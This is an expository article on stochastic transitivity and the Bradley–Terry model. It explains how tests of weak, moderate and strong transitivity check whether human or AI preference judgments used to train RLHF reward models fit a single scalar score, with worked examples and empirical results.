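# Stochastic transitivity tests of whether preference data fit scalar reward models

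## What a scalar reward requires of choice probabilities

Stochastic transitivity is the probabilistic version of the rule that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should prefer A to C. People do not always give the same answer when they compare the same two things twice, so in the 1950s psychologists and economists restated the rule in terms of how often a person chooses one thing over another. The restated rule has weak, moderate and strong versions, each corresponding to a different kind of numerical scale on which the things compared could lie. These scales now matter to AI developers because they train language models against one.

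In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers that a language model gave to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number, and then train the language model towards answers with high numbers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's final internal state into one score. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write p(i,j) for the choice probability, the probability that a judge picks answer i over answer j in one comparison, so that p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, and write r(i) for the score of i. The Bradley–Terry model is then

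p(i,j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The curve σ is the link function, which turns a difference of scores into a probability. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing i over j, log[p(i,j)/p(j,i)], equal the difference of the two scores. The higher-scoring answer is chosen 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons.

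Lambert calls this form a useful approximation that often works well. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the single reward behind it as a strong assumption about the structure of human preference. For example, ten answers make 45 pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model has to produce all 45 choice probabilities from nine free numbers (ten scores, less one because only the differences between scores matter).

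### The conditions and where they came from

Suppose judges have compared every pair in a triple of answers i, j and k, and they choose i over j at least half the time and j over k at least half the time. How often must they choose i over k?

| Condition | Requirement on p(i,k) | If p(i,j) = 0.6 and p(j,k) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) | at least 1/2 | at least 0.50 |
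| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of p(i,j) and p(j,k) | at least 0.60 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | at least the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k) | at least 0.80 |
| Product rule | log-odds of i over k equal the sum of the other two | exactly 0.86 |

The product rule is an equation, while the other conditions are inequalities. For every triple i, j, k, the log-odds of i over j, j over k and k over i must sum to zero, which is equivalent to p(i,j) p(j,k) p(k,i) = p(j,i) p(k,j) p(i,k). In the table's example, the odds of 1.5 and 4 multiply to 6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.857. The rule makes sense only when no probability is 0 or 1, since the log-odds would otherwise be infinite.

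The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak stated the weak and strong conditions for an experiment on wagers. Their paper, *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), credits the terms to B. Vail. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, traces the moderate condition to the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and John Chipman, both writing in 1958. The product rule belongs to the theory of choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. That theory leads to the same formula as Bradley and Terry's, which is why much of the literature uses the label "Bradley–Terry–Luce".

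### What kind of score each condition allows

If WST holds over a finite set of answers, they can be ranked, with ties permitted, so that judges choose the higher of any two at least half the time; if it fails, no such ranking exists. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes WST as ordinary transitivity of the relation "chosen at least half the time". A score based on WST alone gives only rank. He and Natenzon point out that WST allows p(i,k) to be 0.51 even when p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both 0.95. Rank would be enough for picking the best of several candidate answers, but RLHF needs more, because it shifts the language model's output towards an answer by an amount that depends on the size of its reward.

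Moderate transitivity adds some information about size. The main theorem in *Moderate Utility* is that the condition holds if and only if

p(i,j) = F( [u(i) − u(j)] / d(i,j) ),

where u is a score, F is an increasing link function and d is a distance between the items. The distance reflects how different two items are, and so how hard they are to compare: for a fixed gap in score, a larger distance pushes the choice towards a coin toss. One direction of the theorem takes two lines. Suppose the ratio for i and j, and the ratio for j and k, are both at least m. Then u(i) − u(k) is at least m times d(i,j) + d(j,k), and because a distance obeys the triangle inequality, that is at least m times d(i,k). So the ratio for i and k is at least m too. The converse, that moderately transitive data always admit such a score and distance, is the hard part. He and Natenzon need a slightly stricter definition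 for it, under which p(i,k) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. No finite dataset can tell the two definitions apart.

They also measure how restrictive the condition is. For three items in order of preference, with three different pairwise choice probabilities all above one half, WST permits all six rankings of those probabilities by size. Moderate transitivity permits four, and SST permits only the two in which the probability for the first and last items is the largest. With five items, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in seventeen of the rankings that WST permits.

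Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) does not require choice probabilities to depend on the distance between rewards. Davidson and Marschak showed that SST holds exactly when, if judges choose i over j at least half the time, they also choose i over any third item at least as often as they choose j over it. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) expresses SST as a table of probabilities that change in one direction along every row and every column when the items are in the right order. The paper uses SST rather than weak (WST) or moderate stochastic transitivity because, under those milder conditions, no method can estimate the whole table with a worst-case error that vanishes as the number of items grows.

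Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that a scalar score requires strong stochastic transitivity (SST) if the rule connecting scores to choices is left general, so that p(i,j) = F(u(i), u(j)) for some F that rises with the score of i and falls with the score of j. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, points out that people citing this result usually omit a clause of the condition, which says that if p(i,j) and p(j,k) are strictly above one half, p(i,k) must be strictly above both. With the clause, the condition is equivalent to an F that strictly rises and falls. Most authors define SST without it, requiring only that p(i,k) be at least as large as both. F may then have flat stretches, provided that the score still ranks the items by which beats which. In an example Ryan adapts from Luce and Patrick Suppes, there are three answers, and the better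 of any two wins exactly two thirds of the time. This satisfies SST as usually defined, but a strictly increasing rule would have to give the best answer a higher probability of beating the worst than the probability for either neighbouring pair. The difference rarely matters for data, but it does matter when reading theorems. For instance, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes SST as logically equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives, but that equivalence needs the extra clause.

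A general rule F(u(i), u(j)) is still less restrictive than a link function applied to u(i) − u(j). Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs probabilities that satisfy SST but fit no link function of score differences. Among four of his items, A to D, A beats B and C beats D with the same probability, 0.5625. Under any strictly increasing link, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) − u(C) = u(B) − u(D), so A should beat C as often as B beats D, but the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.83. Such a contradiction requires four items. Davidson and Marschak argued that with exactly three items SST is enough for a scale of differences, which is correct except for ties like the two-thirds example. Testing one triple at a time therefore cannot distinguish a common link function from a looser scalar rule.

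Checking the product rule on every triple completely tests Bradley–Terry. If the rule holds, we can set r = 0 for one reference answer and let r for every other answer be its log-odds against the reference. For any two answers i and j, applying the rule to the triple they form with the reference shows that the log-odds of i over j equal r(i) − r(j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) follows because the log-odds of i over k are the sum of the log-odds of i over j and of j over k, and when both are at least zero, their sum is at least as large as either. SST is therefore necessary for Bradley–Terry, but not sufficient.

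### A worked example in log-odds

Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split any set of pairwise results into two parts: one that comes from scores, and a cyclic remainder that no scores can produce. The split is unique and the parts are orthogonal. Their example concerns numerical outcomes, such as a margin of victory, but the algebra works equally well for log-odds, where zero stands for an even chance and a larger number always means a larger probability. For three answers, write the log-odds of 1 over 2, 1 over 3 and 2 over 3 as

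a(1, 2, 1) + b(1, −1, 1), with a and b at least zero.

The vector (1, 2, 1) comes from three equally spaced scores. The vector (1, −1, 1) is a pure cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, all by the same amount. Added together, they give each neighbouring pair log-odds of a + b and the outer pair 2a − b, and the sum around the triple is 3b. Bradley–Terry therefore needs b = 0. SST needs 2a − b to be at least a + b, so a must be at least 2b; WST needs only that a is at least b/2. With a fixed at 1:

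| b | p(1,2) | p(1,3) | p(2,3) | Sum of log-odds around the triple | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0 | Bradley–Terry holds |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | SST holds, Bradley–Terry fails |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 3 | only WST holds |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 9 | cycle |

At b = 0.25 a scalar reward still works, though not with the logistic curve. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the row exactly under a flatter link that gives 0.78 for a gap of 1 and 0.85 for a gap of 2. At b = 1 changing the link is no help. Answer 1 beats answer 2, yet answer 2 does better against answer 3 than answer 1 does, and no single score under any increasing rule allows that. There is still no cycle. Singh and Davidov stress this distinction: results can contain a cyclic part and remain perfectly transitive, as long as the part that comes from scores is large enough to outweigh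 it. (Moderate and strong transitivity coincide in this family, because the two neighbouring probabilities are always equal.)

For larger sets of answers, the cyclic part accounts for most of the dimensions. Ten answers give 45 dimensions, one for each pair, of which scores account for nine and the cyclic part for 36.

A Bradley–Terry fit reveals little of this. When each answer has a free score and each pair is compared equally often, the likelihood depends on the data only through each answer's total wins. These totals are the same at b = 0 and b = 1, so, sampling error aside, maximum likelihood gives identical scores for the two rows. It predicts 0.73, 0.88 and 0.73 for both, and all three predictions are wrong at b = 1. At b = 3 the fit still ranks the answers 1, 2, 3. It predicts that judges will choose 1 over 3 about 67% of the time, but they choose 3 over 1 73% of the time.

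### How SST fails without a cycle

Economists had a reason to distrust SST from the start. Georgescu-Roegen gave it in terms of bundles of goods, and Luce and Suppes later credited a more memorable version to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, so the probability of either choice is one half. The shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and the child always chooses it over the first. SST now requires the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony too, but a real child would still hesitate between them. Moderate transitivity requires only that the child choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony with probability above one half.

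In the story, the two bicycles are easy to compare because they are almost identical, while the pony is hard to compare with either. These preferences are not irrational, and they contain no cycle. The same pattern could easily occur with answers to a prompt. Two drafts that differ by one corrected error are easy to rank, while either is hard to rank against an answer that takes a different approach.

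Tversky and Russo produced the effect in a task with a right answer. They showed inmates of a Michigan prison many pairs of rectangles and asked which rectangle in each pair had the larger area. Among the rectangles were three that He and Natenzon pick out. Rectangle A is slightly larger than B and C, which have equal areas. A and B have similar shapes, and C has a different one. The inmates chose A over B 85% of the time and split evenly between B and C, so SST requires them to choose A over C at least 85% of the time, but they did so 67% of the time. Moderate transitivity holds, because 67% is above the 50% rate for B over C. In the formula with a distance, A's score exceeds B's and C's by the same amount, and A is about 2.4 times as far from C as from B.

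A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, scores C above B because C lost to A less often and so has more wins in total. It predicts that people choose C over B 57% of the time, although B and C have equal areas and the inmates were evenly divided between them. A reward model that made the same error would give an answer more reward merely for being hard to compare with a better one.

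### Random utility does not guarantee SST

A random utility model accounts for inconsistent choices by supposing that each item has a fixed quality plus random noise, drawn afresh at every comparison, and that the judge picks the item with the higher total. In the model's general form, which Block and Marschak (1959) helped to establish in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a choice is a draw from a distribution over complete orderings. Not all random utility models satisfy SST, though people often assume they do because Bradley–Terry is one that does.

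Random utility models must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST) when their noise is independent across items and identically distributed. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) explains that item i beats item j when the noise on j minus the noise on i is smaller than the quality of i minus the quality of j. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, that noise difference has the same distribution for every pair, so all pairs share one link function and SST follows. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) requires both independence and identical distribution because dropping either can give different pairs different link functions.

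Correlated noise plausibly explains the rectangle results. People probably make similar errors when judging two similar shapes, and these errors largely cancel in a direct comparison, leaving the true difference easy to see. He and Natenzon show that if the noise is normal, such models still satisfy moderate transitivity, even when the noise is correlated or unequal. The spread of the difference between two items serves as the distance between them.

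Other kinds of independent noise can produce violations of even WST. Suppose the perceived quality of answer A is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, that of B is 1, 6 or 8, and that of C is 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations, which makes a cycle. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) identifies four experimental subjects whose choices violate WST but are consistent with a random utility model. Each of them could have followed a transitive ordering on every trial, with the ordering changing between trials.

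## Collecting comparisons and running the tests

Every condition concerns choice probabilities, which a tester has to estimate from repeated judgments of the same pair. With a single label, the observed share is 0 or 1, whatever the true probability. When the probability is near one half, the standard error of the share is 0.22 with five judgments, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. In the rectangle experiment, the shortfall from SST was 18 percentage points, which is about 1.4 standard errors with 20 judgments per pair and about three with 100.

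The repeats must also be independent. A person who remembers the last answer will repeat it, so experimenters put unrelated "decoy" comparisons between the ones they are testing. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) shows that if all judgments are independent, ten probabilities describe a judge's choices among five items. If answers to different pairs may depend on one another, describing the choices takes 1,023 free parameters, far more than any realistic experiment can estimate.

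An AI judge has no memory between calls, but it may favour whichever answer comes first, or its answer may depend on how the question is worded. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) therefore asked language models about all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in four wordings and both orders, several times each, with random letters as labels. Sampling randomness has to stay on, because a judge that always returns the same answer to the same prompt gives no new information on the second call.

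The compared pairs must also form loops. If they form a tree, with exactly one path between any two items, some set of scores reproduces every observed share exactly, as long as no share is 0 or 1, so there is nothing to test. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that its test statistic is then always zero. The shortest loop is a triple, and the conditions for WST and SST apply directly only where judges have compared all three of its pairs. Longer loops also provide some evidence about fit, since the log-odds around any loop must sum to zero under Bradley–Terry.

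The best-known RLHF datasets do not meet these requirements. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a crowdworker chatting with a model saw two candidate answers at a time and picked one, so each label covers an isolated pair. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the training pairs came from those rankings. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four answers per prompt, and developers turn the scores into pairs. The last two datasets contain triples, but pairs taken from a single ranking or set of scores cannot form a cycle, even if the same judge would have contradicted that order when asked about each pair separately. Pooled rankings from several people can produce a majority cycle, but that reflects disagreement between the people.

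Some datasets come closer to what the tests need because they have several judgments of each pair. Chawla and colleagues reuse a collection of 4,030 jokes in which five annotators judged each pair. Public chatbot leaderboards have many votes for each pair of chatbots, which makes a test possible, but each vote usually concerns a different prompt, so the test compares the chatbots rather than their individual answers.

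### Why counting cycles misleads

Collecting one label per pair and counting the cycles is an unreliable test, because random choices also produce cycles. The three pairs among three items can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a judge who flips a fair coin for each pair makes 25% of triples cyclic on average. With five items, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns have no cycles, so the same judge produces at least one cycle 88% of the time.

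A judge who follows Bradley–Terry exactly may produce cycles almost as often as one who guesses. Suppose p(1,2) and p(2,3) are both 0.6, so that p(1,3) is 0.69 under the product rule. With one label per pair, the labels then form a cycle 22% of the time. Half of those cycles run in each direction, because the product rule is equivalent to the two directions being equally likely. A cycle rate a little above 20% is therefore consistent with both a perfect Bradley–Terry judge making close calls and a judge who is nearly guessing.

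Counting cycles among majority choices, after many judgments per pair, is better but still unreliable. Regenwetter and colleagues tested people's choices among five gambles. Two sets of choices with two majority cycles each violated WST significantly, while three sets with four cycles each fitted WST well. The count ignores how far each majority is from an even split. It also misses a cyclic part that is too small to reverse any majority. In a simulation by Singh and Davidov with 30 items, ten numerical outcomes per pair and a cyclic part involving four of the items, a test based on the number of cycles detected the cyclic part 8% of the time. A test based on the size of the misfit detected it 82% of the time. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that a different numerical index of intransitivity is not based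 on a model of choice.

### A worked test: choices between gambles

The most famous test of WST is Tversky's (1969) experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less with a probability 1/24 higher, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people's choices to form a cycle. They would ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but would notice the large difference between a and e and choose e.

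Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed roughly this pattern. Each then made 20 choices per pair, four in each of five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to hide the repetition. He argued that the screening does not matter for testing whether a given person violates WST, which seems right because the 20 choices were new data. But because the eight students were selected this way, their results cannot show how common violations are.

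Subject 1 chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column with these frequencies:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much worse the data fit when some ranking has to put every probability on the correct side of one half, as WST requires, than with no restriction. Where an observed share s from n comparisons falls on the wrong side, the best the ranking can do is to set that probability to one half, at a cost of

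C(s) = 2n [ s log(2s) + (1 − s) log(2(1 − s)) ].

Pairs whose shares fall on the correct side of 0.5 add nothing to the test statistic. Under the ranking a, b, c, d, e, three of subject 1's shares are on the wrong side: 0.45 for a over d, 0.15 for a over e and 0.40 for b over e. With n = 20, they add 0.20, 10.82 and 0.81, which sum to the 11.82 that Tversky reported, apart from rounding.

The test should use the ranking that fits best, because WST allows any ranking, so this statistic is the wrong one. Moving a to the bottom gives b, c, d, e, a, which agrees with the data on a against e, the pair that made a large contribution before. The new total is 9.33, made up of 5.23 for a against b, 3.29 for a against c and 0.81 for b against e. None of the other 119 rankings gives a lower total. The correction is much larger for subject 4, who had the highest reported statistic. The ranking c, d,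 e, b, a lowers it from 15.94 to 2.63.

The reference distribution was also wrong. Tversky compared 11.82 with an ordinary chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each offending pair, and called the result significant at the 1% level. That distribution suits a hypothesis that fixes three quantities in advance, but WST only restricts which combinations of probabilities above and below one half are allowed. When a true probability is exactly one half and the ranking allows only one side, sampling error puts the observed share on the allowed side half the time, and the pair then adds nothing to the statistic. The statistic therefore follows a mixture of chi-square distributions with different degrees of freedom, including zero, called a chi-bar-square distribution. The mixture's weights depend on the true probabilities, so a cautious tester uses the mixture that makes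 rejection hardest.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne derived that mixture for WST in 1985 and reanalysed Tversky's experiment. Tversky had rejected WST at the 5% level for five of his eight subjects, but Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one violation remained significant after the reanalysis. They also warn against replacing the joint test with a separate binomial test for each pair, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

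### A test that can support WST

Failing to reject WST is weak evidence that it holds, because tests on small or noisy datasets rarely reject any hypothesis. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that WST fails somewhere, so rejecting it is positive evidence for WST.

The statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest cycle. For each triple, take the observed shares for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. A cycle in one direction would put all three at or above one half, and a cycle in the other direction would put all three at or below it. The cost C(s) from the previous test gives the distance:

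Each triple has two sums of C(s), one over its shares below 1/2 and one over its shares above 1/2. T is the smallest of these sums across all triples.

The test rejects when T exceeds 2.95 at the 10% level, 4.23 at the 5% level or 7.29 at the 1% level. Suppose judges choose 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 with frequency 0.6, and 1 over 3 with frequency 0.7, with 100 comparisons per pair. A cycle of 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 requires raising the frequency of 3 over 1 from 0.3 to 0.5, which gives a total of 16.46. The reverse cycle requires lowering both 0.6s to 0.5, which adds 4.03 each, for a total of 8.05. T is the smaller total, 8.05, so the test rejects at the 1% level.

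| Shares for 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 1 over 3 | Comparisons per pair | T | Rejects at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 100 | 8.05 | yes |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 50 | 4.03 | no |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 100 | 4.03 | no |

In the last row, only the share of 0.6 would have to fall below one half for the data to form a cycle, and 100 comparisons are not quite enough to rule out a true value of one half.

The critical values come from the case in which a false rejection is most likely, where 1 against 2 and 2 against 3 are exact coin tosses but 3 always beats 1. This violates WST because two ties should imply a third. Through sampling error, neither, one or both of the tied pairs contribute a positive amount to the test statistic, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The result is another chi-bar-square distribution, with an upper 5% point of 4.23. Toyoda proves that the same value works for any number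 of items. However, power is lower because every triple has to exceed the threshold, so one close result can prevent rejection.

In the gamble data, Subject 8's choices fitted WST perfectly, with a statistic of zero in Tversky's test. But in Toyoda's test they gave T = 0.81, far below 4.23. The subject chose c over d 60% of the time, e over d 60% and c over e 80%, so lowering one of the 60% shares to 50% would be enough to satisfy Toyoda's null hypothesis. With twenty choices per pair, the data are consistent with WST for this subject but don't establish it.

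Toyoda's theory assumes independent judgments and the same number of comparisons for every pair. Extending it to unequal counts or missing pairs is still an open problem. An earlier method, from Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier's *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (2021), lets the tester stop as soon as the answer is clear, but it assumes that every probability differs from one half by more than a known margin h. In the worst case, the number of comparisons it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of items and with 1/h². In Toyoda's simulations, this method rejected far too often when two pairs were exact ties, which its assumption excludes, but it was generally more powerful than Toyoda's when all probabilities were 0.55.

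### Testing SST against a fitted curve

SST is harder to test than WST because it compares estimated probabilities with one another rather than with a fixed benchmark of one half, as WST does. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that any sequential test of moderate or strong transitivity with guaranteed error rates needs, in the worst case, an infinite expected number of comparisons. This is because p(i,k) may exactly equal the probability it has to match, and no fixed amount of data can distinguish equality from a tiny shortfall.

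Chawla and colleagues test only whether the shortfalls are larger than a scalar model with sampling noise would produce. They use a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial datasets and compares the real one with them.

1. Compute each item's average win rate against all the others, and use it to order the items in every triple.
2. For each ordered triple i, j, k, take the larger of the shares for i over j and j over k and subtract the share for i over k, counting negative results as zero. The average over all triples is the SST deficit.
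3. Fit a curve that predicts the share for each pair from the gap between the two average win rates. The curve can have any shape, provided that it never falls and equals one half at a gap of zero.
4. Simulate the dataset 1,000 times from the curve, with the real number of comparisons for each pair, and recompute the deficit each time. The p-value is the fraction of simulated deficits at least as large as the real one.

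The simulation is necessary because sampling noise makes the deficit positive even when SST holds. If three answers are equally good, the true preference probability for each pair is one half, but the observed shares will vary, and some will fall short of others.

The fitted curve represents a model with a single link function, which is a narrower class than SST. It also uses the average win rate in place of the unknown score. Chawla and colleagues justify this for scores that lie close together, but it can be badly inaccurate when scores are far apart. For example, if 50 answers follow Bradley–Terry, 48 with scores near 0 and two with scores of 5 and 6, the best answer beats the second best 73% of the time. Their average win rates differ by only 0.014, because both beat nearly everything else. If two of the other 48 answers had the same gap in average win rate, the better one would win only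 about 51% of the time. The curve has to give both pairs the same probability, even though a scalar reward fits the data perfectly.

A rejection could therefore come partly from the approximation. One way to check is to simulate many datasets with the same design from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and run the whole procedure on each. If the procedure rejects much more than 5% of the time at the 5% level, its p-values are not trustworthy for the original dataset.

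Differences in wording or order can also create a deficit, because pooling them mixes several sets of probabilities. Chawla and colleagues repeat the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, refitting the curve each time, and their models still show excess deficits. (The "MST" in their tables is a measure of departure from the product rule and has nothing to do with moderate stochastic transitivity.)

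### Testing Bradley–Terry itself

Bradley–Terry is easier to test than WST or SST, since the product rule is an equation. When every pair has enough comparisons, a likelihood-ratio test can use the ordinary chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of compared pairs minus the number of free scores, so a triple has one degree of freedom.

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.88, 0.73 and 0.88. If the observed shares match these with 20 comparisons per pair, the likelihood-ratio statistic is about 8.7, above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The test clearly rejects Bradley–Terry, even though the data contain no cycle.

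Singh and Davidov build their test from the residuals, the differences between the observed results and those the fitted scores predict. They square each residual, multiply it by the number of comparisons for the pair, and add up. They developed the theory for numerical outcomes. For Bradley–Terry they propose the same sum with observed shares and fitted probabilities:

R = sum over compared pairs of n(i,j) × [observed share − σ(r(i) − r(j))]².

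They report that this works in preliminary experiments but do not find it fully satisfactory, because it ignores that the data are binary. A share near one half varies much more by chance than a share near 0 or 1, but R gives both the same weight.

A test can miss a misfit when some pairs have far more comparisons than others. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items in which a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had two or three on average, with the cyclic part in the well-sampled pairs. Summing the residuals over all pairs detected it 11% of the time, compared with 68% when they summed over only the pairs with at least ten comparisons. A tester should choose such a cutoff from the number of comparisons, before looking at the residuals. With at most one comparison per pair, even the numerical version of the test needs outside information, such as the size of the random error or a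 list of suspect items.

Minimax analysis determines how large a departure from a model must be for a test to detect it reliably in the worst case. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, measure the departure by, roughly, the root-mean-square difference between the true probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. When each pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest detectable departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). More items therefore help as much as more repeats, but only when the misfit is spread over the whole table, because one bad triple among hundreds of items barely changes the average.

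Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the result to other link functions that the tester chooses in advance, such as the normal curve. They fit the scores on half of the data and use the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true probabilities and the fitted ones. Correcting this estimate for sampling noise requires at least two comparisons per pair in the second half. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the statistic in data simulated from models with random scores.

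Makur and Singh applied this test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, repeating it over random splits of the data. The test statistic exceeded the Bradley–Terry threshold in about 10% of the splits for small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, and in about 60% for a group of 21. They treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model predicts the same result for both, so some of the misfit could come from voters favouring a position on the screen.

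## What the tests have found in people and AI judges

People's choices usually satisfy WST and moderate transitivity but often violate SST. Barbara Mellers and colleagues concluded this in a 1992 review that He and Natenzon quote, and later evidence fits it. Rieskamp and colleagues list three experiments, from 1961 to 1971, in which 25%, 26% and 46% of triples violated SST. Participants chose between gambles for money, gambles for cigarettes, or celebrities they might like to talk to for an hour. Rieskamp and colleagues call violations of WST "relatively rare". In one study of 38 business managers, for instance, eight made some intransitive choices, but not reliably.

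The percentages for SST are hard to interpret on their own because sampling error also produces violations. If three items are equally good, the observed shares violate SST in about three quarters of triples, because a quarter of triples form cycles and in the rest the outer pair has the largest share only a third of the time. Violations that follow a predictable pattern are better evidence. SST tends to fail when two items are easy to compare and the third is not, as with the rectangles and the bicycles.

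Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, found this pattern in choices between lotteries. The figures here are those given by He and Natenzon. For each of 21 students, the experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then offered a third lottery that was clearly better than the low-risk one. Students chose it over the low-risk lottery 95% of the time, but over the high-risk lottery only 78% of the time. SST requires the second figure to be at least 95%, while moderate transitivity requires at least 50%. Similarly, a lottery clearly worse than the low-risk one lost to it 96% of the time, but to the high-risk lottery only 67% of the time. In the formula with a distance and a normal link, the better lottery is about twice as far from the high-risk lottery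 as from the low-risk one, and the worse lottery is about four times as far.

Moderate transitivity also has exceptions. Rieskamp and colleagues describe three gambles with nearly equal expected values: A pays $3 with probability 0.29, B pays $17.50 with probability 0.05 and C pays $9.70 with probability 0.09. The preference for A over B was 59%, for B over C 72% and for A over C 51%. Rieskamp and colleagues present this as a violation of SST, but 51% is also below the 59% that moderate transitivity requires, so only WST holds. They calculated these percentages from people's ratings of how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other, not from counts of choices.

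### How often people violate WST

The best evidence against WST in people still comes from Tversky's gambles. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data together with four replications, covering 116 participants. With a more accurate likelihood-ratio test, they rejected WST at the 5% level for three of Tversky's eight students, including subject 1. Iverson and Falmagne's more conservative test had rejected it for one.

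They also compared models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, averaged over each model's possible parameter values. In one of their models, a person weighs the difference in prize against the difference in probability. In another, the person's choice switches when the difference in probability passes a threshold. Either model can produce transitive or intransitive choices, depending on its parameters. For 41 of the 116 participants, the data strongly supported an intransitive version over a model that leaves all ten choice probabilities free.

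That 35% is an imperfect estimate of how common violations are, because Tversky and one of the replicators dropped 26 of the 116 people after a pretest, before the main experiment. In the three replications that tested everyone, 31 of 77 people (40%) showed violations. Even the 40% applies only to gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles.

The answer also depends on the method. Regenwetter and colleagues found that WST fitted all 18 participants in their replication, while Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for an intransitive model in four of the same people. The two results are compatible because a test can fail to reject WST for lack of data, and a model with two or three parameters can still predict those data better than one with ten.

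Some people seem to violate WST consistently rather than by chance. Ranyard and colleagues used a separate set of each person's choices to predict who would violate it. The main data strongly supported an intransitive model for 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate WST, but for only five of the other 31.

### Human labels of model answers

Choosing between gambles or celebrities is very different from choosing between answers to a prompt, and the large collections of human labels provide little evidence about whether people's preferences between answers form cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but they tested only AI judges for cycles, not the people who supplied the labels. Most of the prompts come from a dataset built from Reddit and Stack Exchange, in which one answer counts as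 preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher vote score. These labels can never form a cycle because, like other pairs derived from scores, they follow the order of the scores.

The human joke ratings that Chawla and colleagues reuse are better suited to a transitivity test, but each joke appears in only 14 pairs, with five judgments per pair. If the pairs were chosen at random, the whole collection would contain only a few hundred sets of three jokes in which every pair was judged.

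These datasets can therefore show how well a scalar model predicts pooled human choices, but they give little direct evidence on whether the choice probabilities for answers to one prompt satisfy WST or SST. A direct test could be small. For example, a test with ten prompts, three answers to each and 100 judgments per pair of answers would take 3,000 judgments.

### AI judges comparing answers

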